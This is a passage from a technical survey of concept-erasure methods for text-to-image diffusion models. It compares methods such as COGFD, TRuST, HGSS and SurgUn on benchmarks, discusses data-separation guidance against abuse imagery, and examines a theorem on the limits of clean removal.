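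Their method has a language model sort the targets into groups, so that a jay, a macaw and a bald eagle all go under "bird". It doesn't make the model draw a bird instead of a macaw. It trains the model to stop attending to the macaw when it reads the word, as MACE does, with a single edit for the whole group. Each edit adds a term to a cross-attention layer:

output = Wh + ABh

Here h is a word's vector, and A and B are two small matrices. The researchers choose B so that Bh = 0 for vectors in the main directions of a set of bird descriptions. They then freeze B and train only A. Whatever A is, ABh is zero for those vectors, so the layer treats them exactly as before. This is the condition Wb = B from the worked example, imposed from the start. The guarantee becomes approximate when the method finally merges the edits for all the groups into one set of weights.

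In a test that erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four sexual concepts together, a classifier still recognised the erased objects in 4.2% of pictures from the researchers' method, compared with 9.2% for MACE. It recognised the objects meant to be kept in 65% of pictures, compared with 51% for MACE. The researchers also used CLIP to score how well pictures of the broader categories, such as "person" and "bird", matched the word. Their method scored 26.09 and MACE scored 25.51.

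They also tried the method with different versions of B:

| How they set B | Kept celebrities | Kept objects | CLIP score for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starting values, then trained | 79.1% | 56.5% | 25.19 |
| Random, then frozen | 81.1% | 59.9% | 26.08 |
| Chosen to protect the base, then trained | 79.8% | 57.0% | 25.22 |
| Chosen to protect the base, then frozen | 83.4% | 61.5% | 26.21 |

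Most of the gain for the base comes from giving the edit less freedom, rather than from the choice of directions to protect. Freezing a random B, which contains no information about birds or people, gives 0.89 of the 1.02 points gained. Choosing B to protect the base helps more with other celebrities and objects, where it accounts for about half of one gain and a third of the other. This is modest evidence that members of a category share directions with the base.

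Grouping the targets also adds little to picture quality. The score for the base is 26.21 with grouping and 25.98 without it. Grouping mainly saves storage, reducing the size of the edits from 28.5 megabytes to 7. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the targets share no category.

### Erasing part of a concept

A method could also look for the essential part of a concept without choosing its base in advance. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) starts from the effect of a concept's prompt on the network's prediction, and trains a small network to split this effect into four components that sum to it.

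The components differ in how they respond to two kinds of disturbance. Changing the starting noise changes the particular picture, while adding noise to the text vector changes the meaning of the prompt. Each component either stays the same or changes under each disturbance, which makes four combinations. The network is trained by swapping components between the original and disturbed versions and checking that those that should stay the same are interchangeable.

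They then change the component that depends on the text but stays the same from picture to picture. For a church, this should be whatever all churches have in common. The component should contain both the base and the modifier, not the modifier alone. For example, every picture of a "gas pump" has both "gas" and "pump", and both depend on the prompt.

When the same ten objects were erased one at a time, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.4% of pictures and the kept objects in 87.8%, a difference of 78.4 points. Before erasure, both figures were 90.5%. The next best method, from Kumari and colleagues, had a difference of 75.7 points. For artists' styles, the lead over ESD was only half a point.

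The four components may not be separate either. When Zhao and colleagues removed each one in turn, every removal suppressed the target to some extent. The component they had chosen gave the best balance, but the shared effect suggests that the concept wasn't divided very cleanly.

The method is also designed to change as little as possible, stopping when the chosen component has moved by 3% of the size of the concept's whole effect. The researchers call this "shallower" erasure and accept that it leaves the model open to prompts designed to recover the target. For nudity, the 3% limit reduced the number of exposed body parts a detector found from 815 to 227, and a 6% limit reduced it to 80. A very small push seems to be enough to stop a classifier from recognising a church, which is better evidence of how close the church is to things that aren't churches than of what the model has stored.

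### Erasing without any single replacement

Ranjan, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Competition*, drop the single anchor. Their method, SurgUn, is based on *retroactive interference*, a psychological effect in which learning something new makes an older memory harder to retrieve. Someone who gets a new phone number may soon have trouble recalling the old one.

To imitate this, they pair the target's prompt with 100 unrelated "distractors", such as candles, cheese and whales. For a diffusion model, the training minimises

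log E‖ε′ − ε_d‖² − log E‖ε′ − ε_u‖²

where E stands for an average, ε′ is the network's prediction for the target's prompt, ε_d is the noise that would lead to a picture of a distractor, and ε_u is the noise that would lead to a picture of the target. The prediction moves towards the distractors and away from the target. The researchers update only one block of the network, which they choose by trying several blocks and looking at the pictures.

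After this, prompts for the target produce pictures spread over about 30 classes, with no class clearly more common than the rest. The method from Kumari and colleagues mostly produces nearby categories, as intended. On a benchmark of 20 objects, SurgUn removed the target in 95% of tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and kept other objects in 93%. UCE removed the target in 94% but kept other objects in only 39%. The method with anchors kept other objects in 90% but removed the target in only 47%, which is surprising given its good results in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The ranking of these methods evidently depends a lot on the benchmark.

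SurgUn's effect also seems to extend beyond the target's name. Erasing "cat" removed kittens completely, but lynxes still appeared 85% of the time and tigers 93%. The evidence for artists is weaker. The researchers report that erasing an artist's style also removes famous paintings, but their example prompts include the artist's name, as in "The Scream by Edvard Munch". *The Starry Night* came back in the harder test, which uses the title alone.

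Ranjan and colleagues explain that interference in human memory weakens access to an old memory without erasing it. SurgUn may do the same to a concept, which wouldn't help an engineer who wants the concept removed. SurgUn does resist some attacks. In one test, prompts designed to bring back nudity succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 86% for the method with anchors. But, as with the other methods, this doesn't show whether the concept is gone or only hard to reach.

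### A part of the concept or only a neighbour

SurgUn can keep related concepts intact while replacing birds with candles and cheese, so erasure can be selective without the model falling back on the base. Where anchors do help, a close relative works better than the base. Both results favour the simpler explanation that replacing a concept with a near neighbour requires little change to the model. The success of methods that replace a concept with its base is therefore weak evidence that models store concepts as a base plus a modifier.

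This experiment isn't strong evidence against the base-plus-modifier idea, partly because "dog" may not be a pure base for an image model. Every picture of a dog must show a particular kind, and a model asked for "dog" will probably draw a common one. Replacing "English springer" with "dog" may in effect replace it with something like a Labrador, which is further from a springer than another spaniel is. In that case, the experiment compares two specific kinds of dog and doesn't test the general concept.

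Checking for damage to the modifier would be a better test. If a model stores "garbage truck" as "truck" plus "garbage", replacing "garbage truck" with "truck" should also harm the model's images of garbage bins, which look nothing like trucks. Bui and colleagues couldn't check this because their 25 objects include nothing else related to garbage.

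## Methods that erase a combination and keep its parts

"A child drinking wine" is harder to erase than a garbage truck. Children, drinking and wine are all harmless, and a model that lost any of them would be much less useful. The prompt also has no obvious base. An engineer could redirect it to a child drinking juice or an adult drinking wine, just as a centaur could become a horse or a person. A *combination* is a set of concepts like these, which could each stand alone but appear together in one scene.

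*Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) targets such combinations. It aims to make pictures with a given theme, such as underage drinking, much less likely, while the model still draws everything else about as well as before. One difficulty is that many combinations share a theme, so an edit that stops "kids drink wine" may have no effect on "boys drink beer". The other is that suppressing the combination also tends to make the model worse at drawing children and wine separately.

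### Naming the parts and pushing the whole away

Their method, COGFD, begins by writing down what the combination consists of, in a *concept graph*:

1. An engineer enters a combination, such as "kids drink wine", and its theme.
2. A language model, GPT-4, lists the parts (kid, drink, wine), phrases that mean the same ("children consume wine") and narrower phrases with the same theme ("minor imbibes wine"). It also lists narrower terms for each part, such as "toddler" for "kid".
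3. A second copy of GPT-4 checks the list and asks for corrections until it finds no more errors. In one case it objected to "youth drinks beverage", which would have covered lemonade, and the phrase became "youth drinks alcoholic beverages".
4. The program picks a combination from the list and repeats the process, adding the results to the graph.

Training then draws combinations from the graph at random and looks up the parts of each. Let D(p) be the distance between the edited network's noise predictions for a prompt p and the original network's, added up over the early denoising steps. The training minimises

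0.1 × exp(−D(combination)) + 0.9 × exp(D(part 1) + D(part 2) + …)

The first term shrinks as the predictions for the combination move away from the original ones, and the second grows if the predictions for the parts move at all. Before training, every distance is zero and the total is 1. The first term can fall by at most 0.1, so the total can't get below 1 if the distances for the parts add up to more than about 0.105, the natural logarithm of 1/0.9. The formula therefore strongly protects the parts. It has no anchor, so the model may draw anything in place of the combination.

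COGFD changes only the cross-attention layers. The vector those layers receive for "wine" also reflects the words before it, so it differs between "kids drink wine" and "adults drink wine". This probably helps COGFD, because the edited weights can treat the two prompts differently.

The early steps matter because a diffusion model sets the layout and main objects first and fills in the details later. For example, the child is already holding the glass by the time the model works on the texture of a sleeve. Nie and colleagues tested this by training on different parts of the process. In the table, the steps count down from 1,000 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), and a higher CLIP score means the pictures match the prompt better.

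| Steps used in training | Score for the combination | Score for its parts |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 250 to 0 | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| 500 to 250 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 750 to 500 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 1,000 to 750 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 1,000 to 990 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

Training on the first quarter of the process suppressed the combination far more than training on any later quarter, with little extra damage to the parts. Even training on just the first 10 of 1,000 steps was nearly enough. But focusing on the early steps may also make the edit easy to bypass. In one of the tests by Lu and colleagues, the original model began a picture and the edited model finished it. An edit that acts mainly on the beginning seems likely to do badly on that test.

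### How well the parts survive

COGFD needs the list of parts to preserve them. When Nie and colleagues removed the links between combinations and their parts from the graph, the combination's score fell slightly further, from 22.38 to 20.77, but the parts' score fell from 29.75 to 25.02. The ratio of the drop in the combination's score to the drop in the parts' score fell from 8.19 to 1.91. Removing the phrases with the same meaning raised the combination's score to 27.72, presumably because the training then missed many ways of describing it.

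Their main test of collateral damage used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of everyday objects in many painting styles. They took 100 pairs of an object and a style, such as a cat in sketch style, and erased each pair from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then asked for other pairs and had classifiers identify the object and the style. The rivals included SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most to the target, and FMN, which trains the model to pay less attention to the target's name. The percentages of correct identifications were:

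| Method | Object from the erased pair | Other objects | Style from the erased pair | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| COGFD | 93.7 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 97.5 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 91.4 | 42.8 | 89.1 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 89.5 | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 80.9 | 86.3 | 71.8 | 87.5 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 96.1 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 80.2 | 41.1 | 83.0 |

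The older methods for erasing a pair also damage its object or style. After ESD erased a pair, the classifier recognised the pair's object in other styles only 47.5% of the time, compared with 80.2% for other objects. SalUn mostly damaged the style, and FMN mostly damaged the object. If the model stored "cat in sketch style" as a separate whole, erasing it should not have caused this damage. After COGFD erased a pair, the classifier recognised the pair's object almost as often as other objects.

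The researchers kept training each method until the classifiers recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures of the erased pair. Most uses would not require such a strict standard, since a photograph of a cat would be an acceptable response to a forbidden request for a sketch of one. The standard may have caused the competing methods to do more damage than necessary.

COGFD doesn't fully separate a combination from its parts either. As training went on, the scores for the combination and its parts tended to fall together. Their correlation was lower for COGFD than for the four other methods compared, but still about 0.82.

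A method could also stop a model from showing children with wine by damaging its ability to put any two things in one picture, as many methods seem to do in the tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues. The results for other pairs of objects and styles suggest that COGFD mostly avoids this. On 30,000 captions of ordinary scenes, COGFD also lowered the CLIP score only from 30.90 to 30.74, while ESD lowered it to 30.06.

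### Harmful themes

Nie and colleagues collected 100 combinations for each of ten themes, such as underage drinking, child labour and drunk driving. For each theme, they erased one combination and tested the model on the other 99, generating five pictures of each. For example, they erased "child drinking wine" and tested prompts such as "underage teen with a cocktail". People then counted how many of the 495 pictures for each theme showed it. COGFD had the lowest count for all ten themes.

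COGFD probably does better on this test than it would with real users. GPT-4 wrote both the graph and, through ChatGPT, the test prompts, so the graph is likely to contain the kinds of phrase that appear in the test. A user who described the scene in an unexpected way might get a different result.

Choosing the themes also requires judgements that no editing method can make. Two of the ten are Muslims with pork and Muslims drinking alcohol, which someone might want to block for very different reasons from child labour. In another demonstration, the researchers targeted Superman with the prompt "a young man wears blue tights". Erasing that combination may protect a copyright, but it could also stop the model from drawing ballet dancers. The prompt "a strong man with a black bat" has the same problem, because the original model drew it as Batman but it can also describe other things. After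 the erasure, the model no longer drew Batman and could mostly still draw strong men and black bats separately.

### One object in some styles but not in others

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concepts Erasing*, suggest a more everyday use for this kind of erasure. A company might want to stop its model from drawing a public figure in a living artist's style but still let people draw that figure in generic styles.

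Their method, *domain manifold unlearning*, takes the signal from the middle of the denoising network for pictures of an object in the styles to keep, and averages it over the locations in the picture. This gives a list of 1,280 numbers. A running average of these lists during training represents the object, with as little as possible of any one style. Trager and colleagues estimated "car" in a similar way, from many phrases containing the word.

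Training then uses that average as a reference point. If μ is the average and f is the signal for one picture, both scaled to length one, the loss is

- −μ·f when the picture shows the object in a style to keep
- +μ·f when it shows the object in a style to erase

Minimising this pulls the first kind of picture towards the average and pushes the second kind away from it. The ordinary denoising loss, applied to everything except the erased pairs, keeps the rest of the model working.

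In the main experiment, the researchers erased an object in six styles and repeated this for six objects. The table shows how often a classifier failed to find the object in the erased styles, how often it found the object in other styles, and how often it identified other objects correctly:

| Method | Object gone from erased styles | Object kept in other styles | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
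| More training, without the erased pairs | 30.24% | 53.33% | 93.40% |
| Gradient ascent | 97.78% | 1.13% | 97.73% |
| UCE | 82.33% | 57.03% | 48.01% |
| Domain manifold unlearning | 87.07% | 89.36% | 85.63% |
| The same, without the pull | 72.92% | 38.15% | 89.89% |
| The same, without the push | 35.42% | 77.46% | 92.98% |

The gradient ascent result is the most informative about how the model stores concepts. The method only made pictures of the erased pairs less likely, but the object almost disappeared from every other style too, while other objects were barely affected. If the model stored each pair separately, erasing cats in six styles would not have removed them from 45 others. The prompts all share the word "cat", though, so some of the loss could come from the text rather than from a shared part in the denoising network.

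The researchers also estimated how tightly the signals cluster around the average. By their formula, the average cosine with the reference point before training was about 0.71 for the styles to keep and 0.70 for the styles to erase, so in the middle of the network, cats in both groups of styles were about equally close to the reference point. After 1,000 steps, the figures were about 0.87 for the styles to keep and zero or less for the styles to erase. We would expect the starting values if all the styles shared one representation of the object. But vectors from one layer of a network often point in similar directions whatever they represent, so these values would be better evidence alongside the same figure for other objects.

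The results vary quite a lot from run to run. When Xiao and colleagues changed the weight of the new loss from 0.05 to 1, the erasure rate ranged from 77% to 98% with no clear trend. A difference of a few points between methods therefore means little. The method did better on two other versions of Stable Diffusion, with an erasure rate of at least 95% while keeping at least 96% of the object's other styles. The researchers did not test whether someone could recover the erased pairs.

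Objects and styles are also an unusually simple case, because almost any object can appear in almost any style and the benchmark has pictures of every pairing. "Child drinking wine" has three parts that play different roles, and nobody has a comparable set of pictures showing every kind of person consuming every kind of drink.

### Working from the target phrase alone

TRuST, the method of Mansi and colleagues, needs only a phrase, not a list of parts. It retrains the cross-attention weights that a CLIP-based search finds for that phrase, and repeats the search at every step.

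Setting the weights to zero once, without any training, was not enough. When the researchers zeroed the 14 weights they found for "dog", the model still drew dogs, so the concept isn't stored in those weights alone. Zeroing the 23 weights for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also spoiled pictures of unrelated things, such as a realistic man, so those weights evidently have other uses.

The training comes in two versions. The harder one penalises the number of weights that pass the search's threshold. As written, that penalty is a count, which has no useful gradient, so it isn't obvious how training brings it down. The softer one penalises the sensitivity of the network's predictions to its weights:

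β log |∂ε/∂θ|

Here ε is the predicted noise for the target phrase, θ is the model's weights and β sets the strength. Both versions also train the model to keep its predictions for 350 pictures of 80 everyday concepts. Without this training, erasing "dog" also damaged the model's images of cats, though not of mountains or rocks.

Mansi and colleagues recommend the softer version for combinations. Erasing one combination lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 19.3 for the target and from 31.3 to 30.4 for other prompts. With four erased, including "child drinking alcohol" and "drunk person driving a car", the scores were 21.1 for the targets and 30.7 for other prompts. This took 60 training steps, or about 15 minutes, compared with 150 steps and half an hour for COGFD.

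They fairly object that COGFD protects only against the scenarios in its graph. (They also say that it retrains the whole model, but Nie and colleagues describe changing only the cross-attention layers.) TRuST has a similar problem. It has no list of phrases with the same theme, so whether it stops "boys drink beer" depends on how far the edit for "child drinking alcohol" spreads.

The harder version of TRuST erased "cat on the table" but kept "cat under the table", so the edit seems to have removed a relation between the cat and the table while keeping both. The softer version sometimes removed the cat or the table instead. That also prevents the forbidden picture, but it removes a part that these methods are supposed to keep.

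A few examples can't show whether TRuST finds relations in general, and there is reason to doubt that it does, because CLIP often behaves like a bag of words. If CLIP gives nearly the same score to a cat on a table and a cat under one, a search based on that score has little information to distinguish them.

TRuST can also remove things that tend to appear with the target. Erasing Van Gogh's style lowered the style score on 300 prompts from 0.883 to 0.183, but it also lowered the score for the objects in those prompts from 0.933 to 0.817. The researchers traced the second drop to roses, flowers, trees and similar subjects, which Van Gogh often painted. Kim and colleagues found a similar loss of stars after erasing Van Gogh with another method.

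### Editing the prompt's encoding

An engineer can also leave the model alone and change what it receives. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, do this with a method called HGSS. It builds on an earlier method, Semantic Surgery, which finds the words in a prompt that belong to the target and subtracts their vectors:

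new encoding = old encoding − α Σ w_k [E(t_k) − E(empty prompt)]

Each t_k is a word or phrase to remove, E is the text encoder, w_k is the phrase's share of the total, and α sets the strength.

The subtraction works only if the program picks the right words. Semantic Surgery picks them by their CLIP similarity to the target, so if the target is "mammal", it can miss "a poodle running in the park". HGSS looks for the target's name first. If that fails, it searches WordNet, which lists a poodle as a kind of dog and a dog as a kind of mammal. It uses CLIP similarity only if both fail, for names that WordNet may lack, such as brands and art styles.

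HGSS ignores very broad WordNet categories so that it doesn't treat cars and apples as related just because both are objects. It also looks up compound nouns as whole phrases. A bat is a mammal, but the program removes "baseball bat" only if the whole phrase names a kind of mammal. Dhar and colleagues tested language models on much the same problem, using "trenchcoat" and "turncoat".

The second stage is meant to prevent attribute leakage, such as a blue dog appearing when the program subtracts "car" from "a blue car next to a dog". HGSS adjusts the encoding three times during the first part of denoising. Each adjustment makes the attention map for a modifier more like the map for its own noun and less like the maps for the rest of the prompt. The whole method takes about 1.3 times as long as Semantic Surgery.

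Dai and colleagues tested it on SEE, the benchmark on which weight-editing methods erased "vehicle" but went on drawing cars. The percentages are:

| Method | Members of an erased category still appear | Target still appears when the prompt has a second object | Attribute appears on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 91.65 | 92.21 | 35.01 |
| Six weight-editing methods | 81 to 84 | 24 to 33 | 52 to 61 |
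| Semantic Surgery | 29.54 | 80.41 | 82.22 |
| HGSS | 10.02 | 41.44 | 38.30 |

HGSS is by far the best at erasing the members of a category, and its attributes end up on the wrong object only slightly more often than the original model's do. But when the prompt includes a second object to keep, HGSS removes less of the target than weight editing does.

The dictionary search accounts for most of the improvement with categories, because it cut the first figure to 12.19 on its own. But it also lowered the success rate for related concepts that the model should have kept, from 31.22% to 21.39%. Adding the second stage brought that rate back to 30.04%. These rates can't be compared directly with the 53% to 67% for weight editing, because Dai and colleagues used a different set of concepts to keep.

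HGSS did worst on indoor and kitchen objects, where members of the erased category still appeared in 25% and 19% of pictures, respectively. Compound nouns are common in those categories, and the researchers deliberately chose a cautious rule for handling them. That rule keeps the baseball bat from being erased, but it probably also leaves some real targets in place.

The method erases one concept at a time and has no rule for a prompt that is harmful only because of how its parts combine. Like a filter, it offers little protection for a model that anyone can download, since a user can skip the edit.

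### Where the parts come from

These methods get their knowledge of the parts from different places:

| Method | Changes the model | Source of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| COGFD | Yes | A language model |
| Domain manifold unlearning | Yes | Labels on the pictures |
| TRuST | Yes | None; it gets the target phrase and a general set of pictures to preserve |
| HGSS | No | WordNet and CLIP |

In most cases a person or another program supplies the parts, so a successful erasure is weak evidence that the image model stores concepts as combinations of those parts. Someone could give COGFD a graph that splits "unicorn" into "white", "moonlight" and "horn". Training might well erase "unicorn" and protect all three, because the model only has to be able to change its response to one prompt without changing its response to some others. A model that stored "unicorn" as a single concept could easily do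 that.

Versions of these methods that don't protect the parts are better evidence of how models store concepts. When COGFD had no list of parts to protect, erasing a combination also damaged its parts. When gradient ascent erased an object in six styles, the object disappeared from the other styles too. We'd expect both results if a combination and its parts share something inside the model. That could be because the model stores combinations by their parts, or because it stores them as overlapping regions, since a cat in one style overlaps heavily with a cat in another.

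TRuST comes closest to testing the model's own structure, because the method is not given "child" as a part of "child drinking alcohol". But the general set of pictures it protects may include children, bottles and glasses, which would protect some of the parts anyway. A better test would leave every part of the target out of that set and then check which parts the model could still generate.

Another way to supply the parts is to write the training prompts in pairs. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this to erase a person or object while keeping whatever surrounds it. To erase the actor Henry Cavill, the method trains the model to respond to "Henry Cavill waving" as it originally responded to the same prompt with the anchor concept in place of his name. Because "waving" appears in both prompts, the training does not target it. In a test that erased five objects,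 adding such pairs to ESD raised the success rate for other objects from 47% to 73%. Adding varied prompts without matching them in pairs lowered it to 35%.

This method removes one part and keeps its surroundings, which is nearly the opposite of erasing a combination. Engineers could perhaps adapt it by training the model to redirect "child drinking wine" to "child drinking juice" and keep "adult drinking wine" unchanged. They would have to choose which part to replace, a choice COGFD leaves to chance.

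### Leaving one part out of the training data

A developer can avoid the problem by building a model that never learns one of the parts. In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the child-protection charity Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human recommend a version of this to prevent child sexual abuse material. They write that removing abusive material from the training data isn't enough, because some models can combine what they learned from adult sexual content with what they learned from ordinary pictures of children. They ask developers of open models to make their best efforts not to train one model on both kinds of material, and they expect this to have a significant effect.

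The guidance cites *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, which supports the advice with its finding that the success rates for the parts multiply. A model that almost always fails at one part will therefore almost always fail at the compound, however good it is at the other part.

In December 2025, Thorn announced a successor protocol written with the UK AI Security Institute (Thorn, 2025). It adds new practices to the earlier ones and covers every stage from training a model to hosting its output. IEEE, an engineering standards body, has had a project since March 2024 to write a recommended practice on the same subject.

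Separating the data has an advantage over editing because there is no stored concept for a prompt to recover. It also depends much less on listing every way to describe the combination. But developers have to sort enormous collections of pictures before training, using detectors that make mistakes. Other people can also train an open model further on what it lacks. Thorn says only that the separation makes misuse more difficult.

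The approach also works only if the developer can do without one of the parts. Many companies are willing to sell an image model that can't produce sexual content. To prevent pictures of underage drinking in the same way, they would have to leave all images of children or all images of alcohol out of the training data.

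## Mathematical limits on clean removal

The side effects in these experiments may only reflect flaws in current methods. A mathematical limit would also apply to methods that nobody has invented yet. Yian Wang and colleagues proposed one for diffusion models in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026). According to their theorem, the more a target concept overlaps with others inside a model, the more a thorough erasure must disturb those other concepts.

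### Defining overlap, erasure and preservation

The theorem concerns the output of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step. For a prompt p, Wang and colleagues average this output over all locations in the image to get a vector, Φ(p). They mostly use a layer in the middle of the network, at step 25 of 50.

A concept's *activation region* is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose pictures contain the concept. The region for "horse" includes the vector for "a horse in a field", and also the one for "a jockey at the racetrack" if the model draws a horse there. The researchers then thicken each region by adding every point within a distance ρ of it. The *entanglement coefficient* of a target is

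κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover) / (volume of the target's region)

so κ is 0 if the target shares none of its region and 1 if it shares all of it.

An erasure is *ε-robust* if no prompt whatsoever produces the target with a probability above ε. It achieves *γ-preservation* if the average of

‖Φ̂(p) − Φ(p)‖

is less than γ. Here Φ̂(p) is the edited model's vector, and the average runs over prompts for every concept except the target.

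### Deriving the bound

The theorem has two stated assumptions:

- **Smoothness:** Similar vectors give similar pictures. If two vectors are a distance d apart, their probabilities of producing the concept differ by at most L × d, where L is a constant. This must hold between two prompts and also between the original model and the edited one.
- **Minimum movement:** A robust erasure moves every vector in the target's region by at least some distance Δ.

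The proof then has four steps:

1. Take a prompt for which the original model always draws the target. After the erasure, the probability is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε.
2. By smoothness, the prompt's vector must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. Other concepts cover a share κ of the target's region. At least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts therefore have vectors there, and those vectors move just as far.
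4. The average movement for other concepts is at least κ times (1 − ε)/L.

This gives

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

If κ is above zero, no method can both erase the target perfectly (ε = 0) and leave the other concepts' vectors unchanged (γ = 0).

The researchers compared hundreds of pairs of prompts and found that L = 0.174 was large enough for all of them. They estimate that κ is 0.81 for horses. If an engineer wants no prompt to produce a horse more than 5% of the time, the vectors in the horse region must move by at least 0.95/0.174 = 5.46, and the average movement for other concepts is at least 0.81 × 5.46 = 4.42. For castles, κ is 0.27, so the minimum average movement for other concepts is only 1.47.

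The formula also gives the smallest ε possible for a given limit on movement. If the engineer allows an average movement of only 2 when erasing horses, ε must be at least 1 − 0.174 × 2/0.81 = 0.57, so the engineer can't guarantee that every prompt will produce a horse less than 57% of the time. For comparison, when TRuST erased "horse", it moved the vectors for horses by 15.8 on average, those for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and those for castles and cars by 3.1.

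### Testing thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples because computing the volume of a region with hundreds of dimensions is infeasible. They run the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only its name, and pick the target's nearest neighbours from ten related candidates. The estimate is the share of the target's 50 vectors that lie close to at least one neighbour's vector. Two vectors count as close if they are no further apart than a typical pair of the target's own vectors.

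The estimates of κ depend on where and when the researchers measure it. For castles, κ is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. The ranking of concepts by κ is more stable than the values.

They then erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP labelled the resulting pictures, choosing from 65 concepts. The table shows averages over the five targets, with the last two columns relative to the original model:

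| Method | Target gone when named | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRuST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EraseDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| SAeUron (without castles) | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
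| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

No method scored both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbours. The researchers also tested the methods with prompts that describe a typical setting without naming the target, such as a jockey at a racetrack. The original model drew the target for 58.7% of these prompts. STEREO reduced this to 3.5%, but SEOT, which did much less damage to neighbours, reduced it only to 24.5%.

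Most of the damage is to concepts closely related to the removed one, so tests of general quality can miss it. *OPSD-Erase* suppressed ten concepts at once in a newer model, Z-Image, for example by replacing cats with dogs and wine with milk. The model's general scores stayed close to the original's, but they could do so even if the model could no longer draw a close relative of the cat, such as a lynx.

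The table is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems. UCE can take a list of concepts to keep, but the researchers left it empty, and UCE might have done better if the list had included donkeys. Some individual results also passed both thresholds. For example, SEOT erased castles 98% of the time and kept 98% of their neighbours. In the per-target results reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4, only castles and snakes, the two targets with the lowest κ, passed both.

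High-overlap targets did pass in a newer model, SDXL. ESD erased cats (κ = 0.65) 99% of the time and kept 90.9% of their neighbours. The figures were 91% and 85.0% for castles (κ = 0.72), and 77% and 77.1% for dogs (κ = 0.92). Within SDXL, the damage still rises with κ, but we can't use κ to predict how much damage to expect in a different model.

FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so the researchers used a substitute estimate of κ. This estimate was close to 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots, so they couldn't test the theorem's prediction about κ on FLUX. They could still measure the damage, and found that ESD kept only 36% to 41% of the neighbouring concepts, compared with at least 95% of unrelated ones.

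Similar word vectors are probably not the only cause of collateral damage. The researchers found no overlap between any of the five targets and their neighbours in T5, FLUX's text encoder, yet erasure still damaged the neighbours. In SDXL, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely in the CLIP text encoder, but only three showed any overlap in the denoising network. These comparisons are rough because the researchers had to average the two kinds of signal differently.

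### Moving a vector and losing a concept

The theorem puts a limit on how little the other concepts' vectors can move, which is not the same as a limit on how little damage their pictures suffer. Smoothness means that a small movement can't change a picture much. It doesn't mean that a large movement must change it. When ESD erased dogs, it moved the neighbours' vectors by 235 on average and kept 93.5% of the neighbours. STEREO moved them by 257 and kept 1.8%. (These distances are larger than the earlier ones because the researchers measured them at a different layer, without averaging over the picture.)

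Step 3 of the proof is also doubtful. κ is a share of the target's region, but the step requires a share of the prompts for other concepts. The full proof connects the two by also assuming that at least a fraction κ of these prompts fall in the shared region. Suppose a model can generate 1,000 other concepts and horses overlap with seven of them. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the horse region, that would be only 0.7% of the prompts, far below 81%. The assumption is more reasonable if we average over close neighbours only, as the experiments do.

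### When the neighbour is a kind of the target

Many of the neighbours in these tests are examples of the target. Mares alone give horses a κ of 0.78. Adding ponies raises it to 0.81, and the other five neighbours add nothing. But a mare is a horse, so a model that still draws mares has not erased horses. SEE, the benchmark by Saha and colleagues, would require mares to disappear too. Similarly, *GrOCE* (2025), another erasure method, covers mummies, zombies, the Hydra and the Chimera in its tests of erasing "monster".

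The next table counts how many of each target's neighbours are kinds of that target, going by the ordinary meanings of the words:

| Target | κ | Neighbours | Kinds of the target | Neighbours kept by STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0 of 6 | 31.96% |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 1 of 5 | 27.60% |
| Horse | 0.81 | mare, pony, stallion, foal, donkey, zebra, mule | 4 of 7 | 14.71% |
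| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, cub, koala | 4 of 5 | 13.75% |
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 5 of 5 | 1.81% |

STEREO's apparent damage to neighbouring concepts rises steadily with κ, but so does the share of those neighbours that should be erased. Its worst score, for dogs, is close to what a perfect erasure would get, since every neighbour is also a dog. ESD scores well on dogs mostly because it fails to erase puppies and labradors. The collateral damage is clearest for castles, which have the lowest κ, because neighbours such as cathedrals aren't castles.

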